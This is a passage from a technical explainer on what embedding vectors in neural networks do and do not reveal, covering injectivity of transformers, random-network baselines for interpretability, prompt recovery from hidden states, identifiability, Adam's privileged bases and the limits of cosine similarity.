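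Training for any finite number of steps leaves the probability of a collision at 0, because the parameters still have a density after each step. A gradient step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the error and η is the step size. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that this map is also real-analytic, and that the factor by which it stretches or shrinks small volumes is zero only on a set of measure zero. A step can therefore shrink a region of possible parameters, but it cannot reduce the region's volume to zero.

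The theorem requires a smooth activation function, such as GELU, which many language models use. The proof does not cover ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, because its graph has a corner at zero. Injectivity fails if two tokens have identical embeddings, because swapping the tokens then doesn't change what the network computes. Random starting values have zero probability of producing this, but someone could make two embeddings identical by hand.

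Quantisation, which saves memory by rounding parameters to a small set of values, breaks the assumption of a density. Strictly speaking, so does all computer arithmetic, because its precision is limited. This limit could matter for tokens that never occur in the training data, since Lazić and colleagues found that training draws the vectors of such tokens together. A distance that halves at every step never reaches zero, but after a few dozen halvings a computer using ordinary arithmetic can no longer distinguish the vectors.

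Nikolaou and colleagues therefore also looked for collisions in real models. They compared the final vectors of 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, code and other text, covering all five billion pairs. Counting a distance below 0.000001 as a collision, they found none in any of six models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. They then extended each of the ten prompts with the closest vectors by every token in the vocabulary in turn, which gave more than 343 billion pairs per model. They found no collisions among these pairs, or among prompts in models with parameters rounded to four or eight bits. All the tested models had finished training, so the evidence for untrained networks is mathematical.

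### How random layers change distances

Injectivity guarantees that different inputs produce different vectors, but not how far apart those vectors are. The distance matters because a network that maps similar inputs to nearby vectors has already organised its inputs to some extent.

Multiplying vectors by a random matrix with many rows approximately preserves the distances between them. Suppose the matrix has k rows and its entries are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1/k. For two vectors x and y, each row turns the difference x − y into a single number. The square of that number is on average ‖x − y‖²/k, so the k squares add up to ‖x − y‖² on average. Some squares are too large and others too small, but with many rows the errors mostly cancel. The typical relative error of the sum is √(2/k), or about 3% when k is 2,000.

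The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma extends this from one pair to a whole set of points. In a well-known proof from 2003, Sanjoy Dasgupta and Anupam Gupta showed that n points can be projected into k dimensions, with every squared distance changing by at most a fraction ε, if

k ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

For 10,000 points and a distortion of 20%, the numerator is 36.84 and the denominator is 0.02 − 0.00267 = 0.01733, so 2,126 dimensions are enough, however many the points had originally. The proof guarantees only that some random projections to exactly 2,126 dimensions succeed, but using somewhat more dimensions makes failure rare. For vectors of 768 entries, as in a small GPT-2 model, the same formula gives a distortion of about 35%.

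The structure that a random projection preserves depends on its input. Similar image patches remain similar after the projection, which is one reason an agent can sometimes learn from a frozen random encoder. In an untrained language model, however, the random embeddings are nearly at right angles to one another, so "cat" is about as far from "dog" as from "carburettor". Preserving these distances keeps the tokens distinct but does not bring related words closer together.

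An untrained transformer has nonlinear parts as well as random matrices. Li and colleagues found that these nonlinear parts can move the vectors of unrelated inputs towards a single direction. In a 12-layer model of the GPT-2 type, the final vectors of unrelated random inputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.46.

The squeeze begins with the activation function in the feed-forward step. ReLU gives the simplest case. Before ReLU, each entry of a random layer's vector is as likely to be negative as positive. Afterwards no entry is negative, so the vectors of all inputs have shifted in the same direction. For a normally distributed entry z with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of ReLU(z) is 1/√(2π) and the average of its square is 1/2. Two unrelated inputs therefore go from a cosine similarity of about 0 to about

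(1/√(2π))² / (1/2) = 1/π ≈ 0.32

The next random matrix turns the shared part into a new direction, which depends on the random parameters and is the same for every input. Li and colleagues proved that in a simplified network without normalisation or residual connections, the similarity rises with each layer and approaches 1. With tanh, an activation function that treats positive and negative numbers symmetrically, the similarity stays at 0.

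In an untrained transformer, attention increases the similarity between vectors for different sequences, but it does not create that similarity on its own. The attention weights are nearly equal, so each head roughly averages the vectors at the positions it can attend to. Averaging T vectors keeps what they have in common and shrinks the rest. After one ReLU layer, averaging raises the similarity between two sequences from 1/π to T/(T + π − 1), which is 0.98 for sequences of 128 tokens. When Li and colleagues removed attention from the 12-layer model, the similarity fell from 0.46 to 0.25. When they removed the feed-forward steps instead, it fell to about 0.0001, as expected from random projections, because attention with nearly equal weights is close to linear.

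These squeezed vectors are still distinct, as the injectivity theorem requires. Even at a similarity of 0.98, two vectors point about 11 degrees apart.

The readout turns the common direction into a preference for particular tokens. Li and colleagues gave untrained models random sequences of tokens and recorded which token received the highest score. In the 12-layer GPT-2-style model, a single token scored highest for 2.6% to 6.75% of sequences, depending on their length and on the seed, the number that determines the random starting values. In a similar model with 1.2 billion parameters, the range was 3.95% to 10.2%. If all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary were equally likely to score highest, each would do so for 0.002% of sequences. The token that scored highest most often was different for different seeds.

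Li and colleagues describe this preference as robust across architectures, but it was far weaker in their LLaMA-style model. There the favourite token came first for only six to nine in every 10,000 sequences, and chance alone would usually put some token first in four or five. The gate in LLaMA's feed-forward step probably explains the difference. It multiplies the activation function's output by other random sums, which are negative as often as positive, so the shared positive shift largely cancels out. The squeeze therefore seems to depend on a design choice that many recent models do not share.

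Some effects of the random start survive training. Li and colleagues trained four LLaMA-style models from different seeds on the same roughly ten billion tokens, in the same order. They compared how strongly certain entries of the final vectors responded to random inputs before and after training. The correlations were weak, but a statistical test still matched every trained model to its own starting values and not to another seed's. These response patterns can therefore help trace where a model came from.

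The random start may also influence how trained models distribute their attention. Untrained attention averages over all the positions so far, so the variance of its output at position i is about 1/i of the original variance. The first token keeps all its variance and so stands out before training. Trained language models often give the first token a large share of their attention even when it is irrelevant, a pattern called an attention sink. Li and colleagues trace this pattern to the initial difference in variance.

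### Features that look like concepts

A network could keep every prompt distinct and still have no feature for anything a person would recognise. The usual tool for finding such features is the sparse autoencoder, which also produced the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. It is a small, separate network that learns to rewrite an activation x as the sum of a few directions from a long list:

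z = f(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

The vector z often has 32 or 64 times as many entries as x, but the function f sets nearly all of them to zero. Each entry of z, called a latent, has its own direction in W₂, and x̂ is the sum of the active latents' directions plus a constant. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make x̂ close to x while using few latents at a time. Researchers hope that each latent will then respond to one recognisable thing. To check this, they have a language model describe the texts that activate a latent most, and then compute an interpretability score that measures how well the description predicts where else the latent is active.

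*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of Pythia language models with ones trained on the activations of copies with random parameters. The models ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In many settings the interpretability scores were similar for trained and random models, and for the largest model the two curves overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest models, and earlier research on single-layer transformers had also found that the scores differed between trained and random models.

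Heap and colleagues ran another control that helps explain the similarity. They gave each token in a trained model a new random vector every time it occurred, so two occurrences of "harbour" had nothing in common. The scores fell to about chance. But in an ordinary random network, every "harbour" starts from the same random vector, and later layers preserve enough of it for the autoencoder to give the word its own latent. The description "the word harbour" then predicts that latent's activity very well, although the network has learned nothing about harbours.

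Heap and colleagues found different kinds of latents in trained and random models when they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers had more abstract features, while latents in the random models responded to one or a few tokens at every depth.

Random layers may also preserve a more general structure in their input. A piece of text mentions only a few of the things it could mention, so its vector could be a sum of a few directions out of many. This sum can be written as Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives WDz, which combines new directions, the columns of WD, with the same sparse z. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks with nonlinear layers can make this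 structure more pronounced. They did not determine which of these effects matters most in language models.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested the autoencoders instead of the network. It used trained language models but restricted parts of the autoencoders to random values. In one version, each direction in W₂ had to stay close to its random starting point. These autoencoders nearly matched ordinary ones, with an interpretability score of 0.88 against 0.90. In a comparison using another type of autoencoder, the restricted version accounted for 79% of the variation in the activations, against 85% for the ordinary one.

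In this version, a direction could still move until its cosine similarity with its starting point fell to 0.8, at which point 36% of its squared length comes from learning. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the share of variation fell to 58%. The frozen autoencoders were also worse at editing facts, scoring 0.57 to 0.62 where ordinary ones scored 0.72 to 0.74. This test involved changing latents to make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, without altering its answer about which language Parisians speak.

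Autoencoders with frozen directions matched the 0.70 score of ordinary ones at using a single latent to pick out a known concept, such as a profession or a programming language. The autoencoders had 73,728 latents, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that with so many, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some of which occurred much more often than others. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation. Three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all among the most frequent, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can evidently reconstruct activations well without finding the features that produced them.

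A test without autoencoders gave a much sharper contrast between trained and random networks. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) collected example words for 175 concepts, such as animals, emotions and professions. They looked for single entries in the activation vectors whose sign, plus or minus, separated the examples from the rest of the vocabulary. The trained models had such entries for all 175 concepts in Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and for 168 of the 171 that could be tested in Mistral 7B. With random parameters, the counts were 0, 0 and 11 out of 175.

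The 11 concepts in the random Mistral model may be coincidences. Its smaller vocabulary probably contains fewer of the example words as single tokens, and a small set of words is more likely to agree by chance. Nalagatla and colleagues also searched for groups of related words without specifying concepts in advance, starting from 200 different words. They found no groups in the random Qwen and Gemma models and one in the random Mistral model, made up of "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding".

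These results are consistent because detecting a word is different from representing a kind. A latent can score well on Heap and colleagues' test by responding to a single word, which is possible in a random network because each word keeps its own vector. To pass Nalagatla and colleagues' test, different words for the same kind of thing must have something in common. Random embeddings give "cat" and "dog" nothing in common, and random layers can't add it, since no part of the network has learned anything about cats and dogs. Under the middle definition of a concept, which requires a representation of a kind or property, an untrained language model has at most the means to detect words.

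If a trained network scores no higher than a random one, its score is not evidence of learning. The network may still have learned a great deal that the score does not measure, and in the Pythia models the spread of the latents over tokens showed that it had. If the trained network scores higher, the choice of baseline still matters, because training changes the sizes of the parameters as well as their arrangement. Heap and colleagues therefore made some random copies in which each matrix had the same mean and variance as its trained counterpart. On several measures, these copies resembled the trained models more closely than Pythia's actual starting values did.

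The conclusions also depend on what the experimenters randomise. Heap and colleagues randomised the language model, so their result concerns what we can infer about training from a score. Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoders, so the features they found could still reflect what the model had learned.

### What could be decoded and what the network can use

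An untrained network's final vector almost surely determines the prompt, so in principle one could work out from the vector anything that follows from the prompt, such as whether it is in French or how many names it contains. An encrypted letter contains its message in the same sense. Information is decodable from a vector if some procedure, however elaborate, can compute it from the vector. It is usable by the network if the network's later computation can draw on it to produce a suitable output.

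Nikolaou and colleagues designed a method, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from its vectors. The vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so SIPIT can recover the tokens in order. It runs the model on candidates for the first token until the result matches the observed vector, then moves on to the second. On the smallest GPT-2 model, it recovered all 100 test prompts exactly. Each prompt had 20 tokens and took 28 seconds on average, compared with more than an hour when it tried candidates in random order. The method requires the model's parameters and the vectors at every position. The final vector alone is enough in theory, but Nikolaou and colleagues did not offer an efficient way to recover the prompt from it.

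SIPIT is guaranteed to recover the input tokens from slightly inaccurate vectors only if the error at each position is less than half the smallest distance between the vectors that different tokens would produce there. If a network places those vectors closer together, the guarantee covers only smaller errors, even though the network has lost no information in the mathematical sense.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search on GPT-2. With a moderate number of search steps and candidate tokens, it recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. With twice as many steps and five times as many candidates, it recovered 97.5%, at about 27 seconds per token. Most of the errors involved common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbours. The hidden states contained the information in every case, but extracting it took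 a great deal of computation outside the network.

Computation outside a network can also make the network appear to use information. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a common method for testing whether a network follows a particular algorithm in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Take the sentence "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave the keys to", which should continue with "Anna". An algorithm for this task might store which name occurs only once. To look for this stored item, experimenters learn a map that translates the network's activations into new coordinates. They replace the coordinates that supposedly hold the item with those from another sentence, translate back, and let the network finish. If the answer changes as it would under the algorithm, the test counts as a success.

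Most researchers allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues allowed more flexible ones and reached 100% success on this task with randomly initialised language models, which cannot do the task. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible map can align any network with any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, one being that different inputs produce different activations. When every sentence has its own vector, a flexible map can assign each vector whatever meaning the algorithm requires, so the map can perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

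Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this problem, but a linear map would miss any information the network stores in nonlinear form. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be. The complexity a map needs is still informative. As the Pythia models trained, simpler maps became sufficient for perfect success on the task with the names.

Training achieved this by changing the form of the information about the prompt and the ability of later layers to use it. It could not have added information about the prompt, because the final vector already determined the prompt before training. For example, Zhong and Andreas's random layers could help to add ten-digit numbers once training had adjusted the embeddings and the readout around them.

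## What does an embedding vector tell us when taken alone?

The numbers in a vector depend partly on a choice of coordinates that doesn't affect what the network does. If someone changes the vectors and adjusts the later computation to compensate, every output stays the same. Any property of the vectors that such a change can alter is a poor guide to what the network has learned.

### Rotating and stretching

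Suppose a tiny network has the embeddings cat = (1, 0), dog = (0.8, 0.6) and car = (0, 1). To score "sleeps" as the next word, it takes the dot product of the embedding with a readout vector, (2, 1). The scores are 2 for "cat", 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 for "dog" and 1 for "car". The cosine similarity is 0.80 between cat and dog and 0.60 between dog and car, so dog appears closer to cat than to car.

The table shows three other versions of this network. One rotates every vector, including the readout, by 90 degrees. The other two multiply the entries of each embedding by fixed numbers and divide the entries of the readout by the same numbers.

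| Version | cat | dog | car | Readout | Cosine, cat and dog | Cosine, dog and car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Rotated by 90° | (0, 1) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 2) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Stretched by 2 and 0.5 | (2, 0) | (1.6, 0.3) | (0, 0.5) | (1, 2) | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| Stretched by 0.5 and 2 | (0.5, 0) | (0.4, 1.2) | (0, 2) | (4, 0.5) | 0.32 | 0.95 |

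All four versions give the scores 2, 2.2 and 1. Rotation changes the individual entries but keeps lengths and angles. Stretching changes the angles too. Someone who saw only the embeddings in the last row would conclude that dogs are much more like cars than like cats.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, states the general rule. If a network multiplies a vector h by a readout matrix W, then for any invertible matrix D,

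(WD⁻¹)(Dh) = Wh

so replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹ changes nothing in the output. Rotations are the special case in which D also preserves lengths and angles. Papageorgiou (2026), in *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints*, proves the rule for rotations and concludes that researchers should not interpret the coordinate values of embeddings.

Cain tested how much this matters in trained networks by inserting such a matrix before the last layer and its inverse into the last layer. In a small network that recognised handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between two images changed by 0.13 on average. Cain also listed each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change. The number of neighbours on both lists, divided by the number on either, averaged 0.72. That corresponds to keeping about eight of the ten, so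 fewer neighbours changed than the 28% Cain infers. In a network that classified photographs, the cosines changed by only 0.05 on average, but the neighbour overlap was almost the same.

The changes we can make to a transformer's vectors without affecting its output depend on where in the model the vectors are. For example, doubling one entry of γ and the matching entry of β in the last normalisation, then halving the matching row of the readout matrix U, leaves every score unchanged. We can therefore rescale each coordinate of the final vector freely. But if the model reuses its embedding table as the readout, halving a row of U also changes the input embeddings, so this rescaling no longer preserves the scores.

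The residual stream as a whole can be rotated without changing the model's output, but it can't be stretched. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) describes how to rotate the embeddings, undo the rotation where each attention or feed-forward step reads the stream, rotate what the step adds, and undo the rotation again at the readout. This works because normalisation divides a vector by its length, which rotation preserves. It requires first folding γ, the normalisation's learned scale, into the matrix that follows it. Stretching doesn't work because it would change the lengths of different vectors by different factors.

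### What equal predictions fix

Two networks that make exactly the same predictions may still have different internal vectors. The degree to which a model's predictions determine its vectors is called its identifiability. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2021) published a version of a precise identifiability result for the vectors just before the readout, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) builds on it.

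The result covers models of the form

p(y|x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

where f(x) is the final vector for the input x, g(y) is the readout vector for the output y, and both have d entries. Language models that predict the next token have this form, as do ordinary image classifiers. The theorem says that if two such models give the same probabilities for every input and output, and one of them meets a condition called diversity, then their vectors differ only by an invertible linear map: f(x) = Af′(x) for some fixed matrix A.

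Diversity means that the final vectors span all d available dimensions, and that the differences between readout vectors do too. Only the differences between readout vectors matter because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax's output. A model needs at least d + 1 possible outputs to have d independent differences. The smallest GPT-2 has 768-dimensional vectors and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, far more than the 769 it needs, although the count alone doesn't guarantee that the differences span all 768 dimensions.

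The tiny network shows what goes wrong without diversity. Suppose it chooses only between "sleeps", with readout (2, 1), and "barks", with readout (0, 0). Its predictions for "dog" then depend only on twice the first entry of dog's vector plus the second, which is 2.2. Dog could move from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, 1) without changing the predictions. If cat and car stay at (1, 0) and (0, 1), no linear map describes this change, because a linear map that leaves those two vectors unchanged leaves every vector unchanged. Adding a third word with readout (0, 1) rules out the change, because that word's score of 0.6 fixes dog's second entry, and the score of 2.2 for "sleeps" then fixes the first.

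The proof generalises this. Choose one output y₀ for comparison. Taking logarithms gives

log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

By diversity, d of the differences g(y) − g(y₀) point in independent directions. Let these be the columns of a matrix L, and let L′ contain the corresponding differences from the other model. Equal predictions then imply Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x) for every x. Since L is invertible, f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀf′(x), so A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ. A must be invertible, because otherwise the vectors f(x) would lie in a smaller subspace.

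Equal predictions therefore fix some properties of the vectors and not others:

| Property | Under rotation | Under any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the outputs | Fixed | Fixed |
| Which vectors are weighted sums of which others | Fixed | Fixed |
| Whether two differences are parallel, such as puppy − dog and kitten − cat | Fixed | Fixed |
| Whether a linear classifier can separate two groups | Fixed | Fixed |
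| Lengths, angles and cosines | Fixed | Can change |
| Nearest neighbours | Fixed | Can change |
| Values of individual entries | Can change | Can change |

Adding the same vector to all the readout vectors doesn't change any probability, but it can change the cosine between them. For example, the readout vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding (5, 5) to both gives (6, 5) and (5, 6), which have a cosine of 0.98.

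The theorem does not apply to earlier layers, because the rest of the network processes their vectors nonlinearly. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) proved an approximate version for these layers in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*. It covers two ideally trained networks that compute the same outputs and whose layers after a certain point stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. The two networks' vectors at that point match after a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most a constant times √(2L + L²). If the later layers preserved distances perfectly, L would be 0 and the match would be exact. The guarantee weakens quickly as L grows, since the square root is already 0.46 when L = 0.1. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that L is hard to measure in real networks.

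### When predictions are only nearly equal

Separately trained networks never make exactly equal predictions. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that identifiability theory usually assumes infinite data and training that reaches the best possible solution. The theorem would be more useful if nearly equal predictions implied nearly matching vectors, but whether they do depends on how we measure "nearly equal".

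The usual measure of how much two distributions differ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when they are identical. It weights each difference in log-probability by the probability of the outcome, so unlikely outcomes barely affect it. Suppose that for a photograph of a cat, one model gives "dog" a probability of 1 in 10,000 and "truck" 1 in a million, and another model swaps the two. The KL divergence between them is less than 0.0005. Yet the swap changes each of those log-probabilities by 4.6, and by the equation in the proof, differences between log-probabilities determine the vectors.

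Nielsen and colleagues (2025) used this weakness to construct pairs of models with almost the same predictions and unrelated vectors. In one model, every readout vector has the same length ρ, and each final vector is closest in direction to the readout vector of its preferred label. The other model assigns the same readout vectors to different labels and moves each final vector so that it keeps its angle to the preferred label's readout vector. As ρ grows, both models become certain of the same labels, so their differences over the remaining labels contribute less and less to the KL divergence. The divergence fell from 0.89 at ρ = 3 to 0.0001 at ρ = 18. The mean canonical correlation between the two models' vectors, which is 1 if the two sets are linear transformations of each other, stayed near 0.001 throughout.

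They saw something similar in image classifiers whose final vectors had only two entries. After one training run, the group of truck vectors lay between those for cars and ships, and after another it lay between those for cars and horses. The two networks had almost the same test error, and their mean canonical correlation was 0.55. But the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their predictions were not close even by the lenient measure. The example therefore shows only that about equally accurate models can arrange their vectors differently, which is a weaker claim than the theorem's. Two entries also leave little room for arranging the classes, and in another experiment wider networks agreed more closely with one another.

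A stricter measure gives a better guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the models' scores directly. They shift each model's scores so that they average 0 for every input, then take the root mean square difference between the two models, d_logit. They proved that

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d_logit² / (mμ)

where m is the number of entries in the final vectors and μ is the variance of the scores along the weakest of the m directions in which they vary. If the scores vary enough in every direction, a small difference in scores guarantees nearly matching vectors.

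A small KL divergence limits d_logit too, but only if neither model gives any output a probability below some τ. In that case, d_logit² is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.001 would then guarantee only that d_logit² is below about 23,000.

The difference has practical consequences in distillation, where one network learns to imitate another. In the same paper, Nielsen and colleagues trained a teacher network to recognise 33 kinds of bird, along with attributes such as crest colour. They then trained student networks to copy only the teacher's predictions of the kind of bird.

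| Network | Accuracy on kinds of bird | Accuracy of a linear classifier on attributes | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student that minimised KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student that minimised absolute score differences | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student that minimised squared score differences | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

The student trained to minimise KL divergence was the best of the four at naming birds, but a linear classifier could recover almost nothing from its vectors about attributes such as crests, where guessing would give 3%. However, the students that copied scores also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence, so some of the gap may come from how well each training method worked rather than from what KL divergence does not measure. The experiments did not include language models.

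Nelson and colleagues measured how well the vectors match in pairs of models with the same design, trained separately on the same data. For each pair, they found the transformation that best mapped one model's vectors onto the other's, then calculated the error by dividing the average remaining distance by the diameter of the whole set. For two training runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the error was 0.150 after the best rotation and rescaling and 0.131 after the best linear map. For a pair of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image, the errors were 0.109 and 0.036.

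Nelson and colleagues call the linear match between the language models excellent, although an error of 13% of the diameter is not small. The more interesting result is that the linear map improved so little on rotation. In theory, two runs could stretch their vectors in quite different ways without changing the predictions. These two apparently stretched theirs in similar ways, so something else in training must limit the stretching.

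### Why some axes stand out

Some directions in the vector space may be more informative than others, even though a rotation does not change the network's predictions. Some parts of a network favour the coordinate axes because they process each entry of a vector separately.

The activation function in the feed-forward step is one example. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and rotating the result by 90 degrees gives (0, 1). Rotating first turns (1, −1) into (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The results differ, so a later matrix can't simply undo a rotation made before ReLU. One can still reorder the entries, or double one of them and halve the parameters that multiply it, without changing the output. The activation function acts on each entry separately, which distinguishes individual entries inside the feed-forward step from arbitrary directions.

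No activation function acts on the residual stream itself, so its axes should be arbitrary. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) of the AI company Anthropic investigated evidence that they are not. They provisionally attributed this to Adam, a common rule for updating parameters during training. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, they ruled out layer normalisation and the limited precision of computer arithmetic as causes.

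Adam divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. On the first step, this makes all parameters change by about the same amount. Suppose the gradient is (3, 1). Plain gradient descent moves against it in the ratio 3 to 1, whereas Adam moves against (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (2.83, −1.41). Adam now moves against (1, −1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original coordinates, so its step has changed direction although the problem is the same. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* explains that rotating a network's parameters, training it and then undoing the rotation gives the same model with gradient descent but a different one with Adam.

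Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, tested this inside attention heads. Multiplying the query matrix Q and the key matrix K by the same rotation R doesn't change their product M = QKᵀ, because (QR)(KR)ᵀ = QRRᵀKᵀ = QKᵀ, so every attention score stays the same. Singh made pairs of small transformers that differed only by such rotations and trained both models in each pair on the same examples in the same order. A comparison pair differed instead by random changes of about one part in ten million.

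With gradient descent, the rotated pair stayed together to within rounding error. With Adam, the rotated pair's outputs separated at the first step by about 10,000 times as much as the comparison pair's. At the end of training, the rotated pair's M matrices differed by 56% of their size. Training with Adam therefore produced different attention patterns from two starting points that computed exactly the same function. Singh also proved that a training rule that applies the same fixed function to each gradient entry separately can respect all rotations only if that function is linear.

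The preference for axes seems to help transformers learn. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) found that a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters learned significantly worse with Adam when a random rotation mixed its parameters. The effect depends on the network's design. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024), rotation harmed transformers but hardly affected ResNet-50, an image network.

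Nalagatla and colleagues found single entries in trained models whose signs separated animals or emotions from other words, possibly because Adam favours certain axes. But the residual stream of a finished model can be rotated without changing the model's outputs, and most of these entries would then no longer separate the categories. A coordinate can therefore reflect how a network was trained even though the network's predictions don't depend on the choice of axes.

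Separate training runs need not use the same axes either. The error was 0.219 when Nelson and colleagues could only reorder the entries of one Pythia model's vectors and flip their signs, compared with 0.150 when they could rotate the vectors. They then chose axes for each model separately using independent component analysis, which looks for axes along which the values are as statistically independent as possible. This closed 25% of the gap between these errors for the Pythia models and 59% of the corresponding gap for a pair of masked autoencoders. The vectors as a group evidently contain some information about their natural axes.

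### Cosine similarity and similarity of meaning

People often use the cosine between two embeddings to measure how similar two words, documents or products are. The stretched versions of the tiny network show how this can mislead, and the same problem can occur in systems that people use. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) analysed models that recommend products by taking the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. They found that whether the cosines are well defined depends on the penalty used in training to discourage large parameters.

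One common penalty applies to the product of the two sets of vectors. Stretching one set and shrinking the other leaves this product unchanged, so every stretched version is an equally good solution. Steck and colleagues showed that one permissible choice makes the cosine between any two different items 0, as if each item resembled only itself. In their simulation of 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five groups, reasonable choices of stretching gave very different similarities between items.

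Another common penalty applies to each set of vectors separately, which determines how much they are stretched. In the tiny network, the squared lengths of cat, dog and the readout add up to 7 in the original version, 11.65 when stretched by 2 and 0.5, and 18.1 when stretched by 0.5 and 2. Of the three, such a penalty would favour the original version, with its cosine of 0.80, because its numbers are smallest. That doesn't show that cats and dogs are alike to that degree, and Steck and colleagues therefore leave open whether the unique cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning. Such a penalty may also help explain why the two Pythia runs differed by little more than a rotation.

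Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from how people train the embeddings. If training keeps every vector at length 1, stretching is no longer possible. In the tiny network, cat = (1, 0) keeps its length only if the first entry stays the same size, and dog = (0.8, 0.6) then keeps its length only if the second does too. Dividing the vectors by their lengths after training doesn't help, because the angles already reflect whatever stretching the training happened to produce. Many systems for comparing images or sentences normalise their vectors during training.

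Bouhsine overlooks an exception in the proof. Multiplying the first entries of (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) by 1.22 and their second entries by 0.71 keeps both vectors at length 1 but changes their cosine from 0 to 0.5. The proof therefore works only if the vectors are varied enough, which they normally would be in a large vocabulary.

Even when the angle between two vectors is well defined, it may not measure similarity of meaning. Reizinger and colleagues describe a case where theory connects the two. SimCLR, a method for training image networks, pulls together the vectors of altered copies of the same picture and pushes other vectors apart. Under certain assumptions, its best solution recovers the factors that produced the images, such as position and colour, up to a rotation. One assumption is that the alterations vary these factors equally in every direction, but the heavy cropping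 that SimCLR relies on does not.

Researchers who have only a finished model can remove the effects of stretching by whitening the vectors, or transforming them so that they vary equally in every direction. Cain describes this as choosing a standard set of coordinates. Whitening cat, dog and car gives a cosine of 0.69 between cat and dog in all four versions of the tiny network. But this cosine depends on which vectors one includes. If car counts twice, perhaps because the word is more common, the cosine rises to 0.81.

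Cosines can also be high for reasons unrelated to meaning, as with the vectors for Gemma 3's reserved tokens and for unrelated inputs in an untrained transformer. A high cosine is therefore evidence of similar meaning only when something else supports that interpretation, such as a suitable training objective or a check against people's judgements.

### What can be intrinsic

A property is intrinsic here if it stays the same under every change of coordinates that the rest of the network can undo. A single vector has almost no such properties. For any two non-zero vectors, some invertible matrix turns one into the other, so the vector for "cat" could be (1, 0), (0, 1) or (17, −3), depending on the readout. If the network can undo only rotations, the vector's length is also intrinsic, though its direction still isn't.

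Two vectors together tell us little more than one. Unless they are parallel, stretching and similar changes can give them any angle strictly between 0 and 180 degrees. In a model whose vectors have 768 entries, even 768 vectors have no fixed relations to one another if they point in independent directions. A larger set does have fixed relations, as in the tiny network, where dog equals 0.8 times cat plus 0.6 times car in every version. Such relations are properties of the set rather than of any single vector, and they include the parallel differences and linear boundaries that researchers often look for in embeddings.

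The embeddings of cat, dog and car still don't determine what the network will do, because they are compatible with any scores for "sleeps" that fit the relation between them, including scores that rank the three words in the opposite order. Adding the readout determines the score, even for a single vector. For example, (0.8, 0.6) with the readout (2, 1) gives 2.2 in any coordinates. For an embedding at the bottom of a transformer, the readout in this sense is all of the later computation. This is also why Nikolaou and colleagues could recover a prompt from its vectors only by running the model that produced them.

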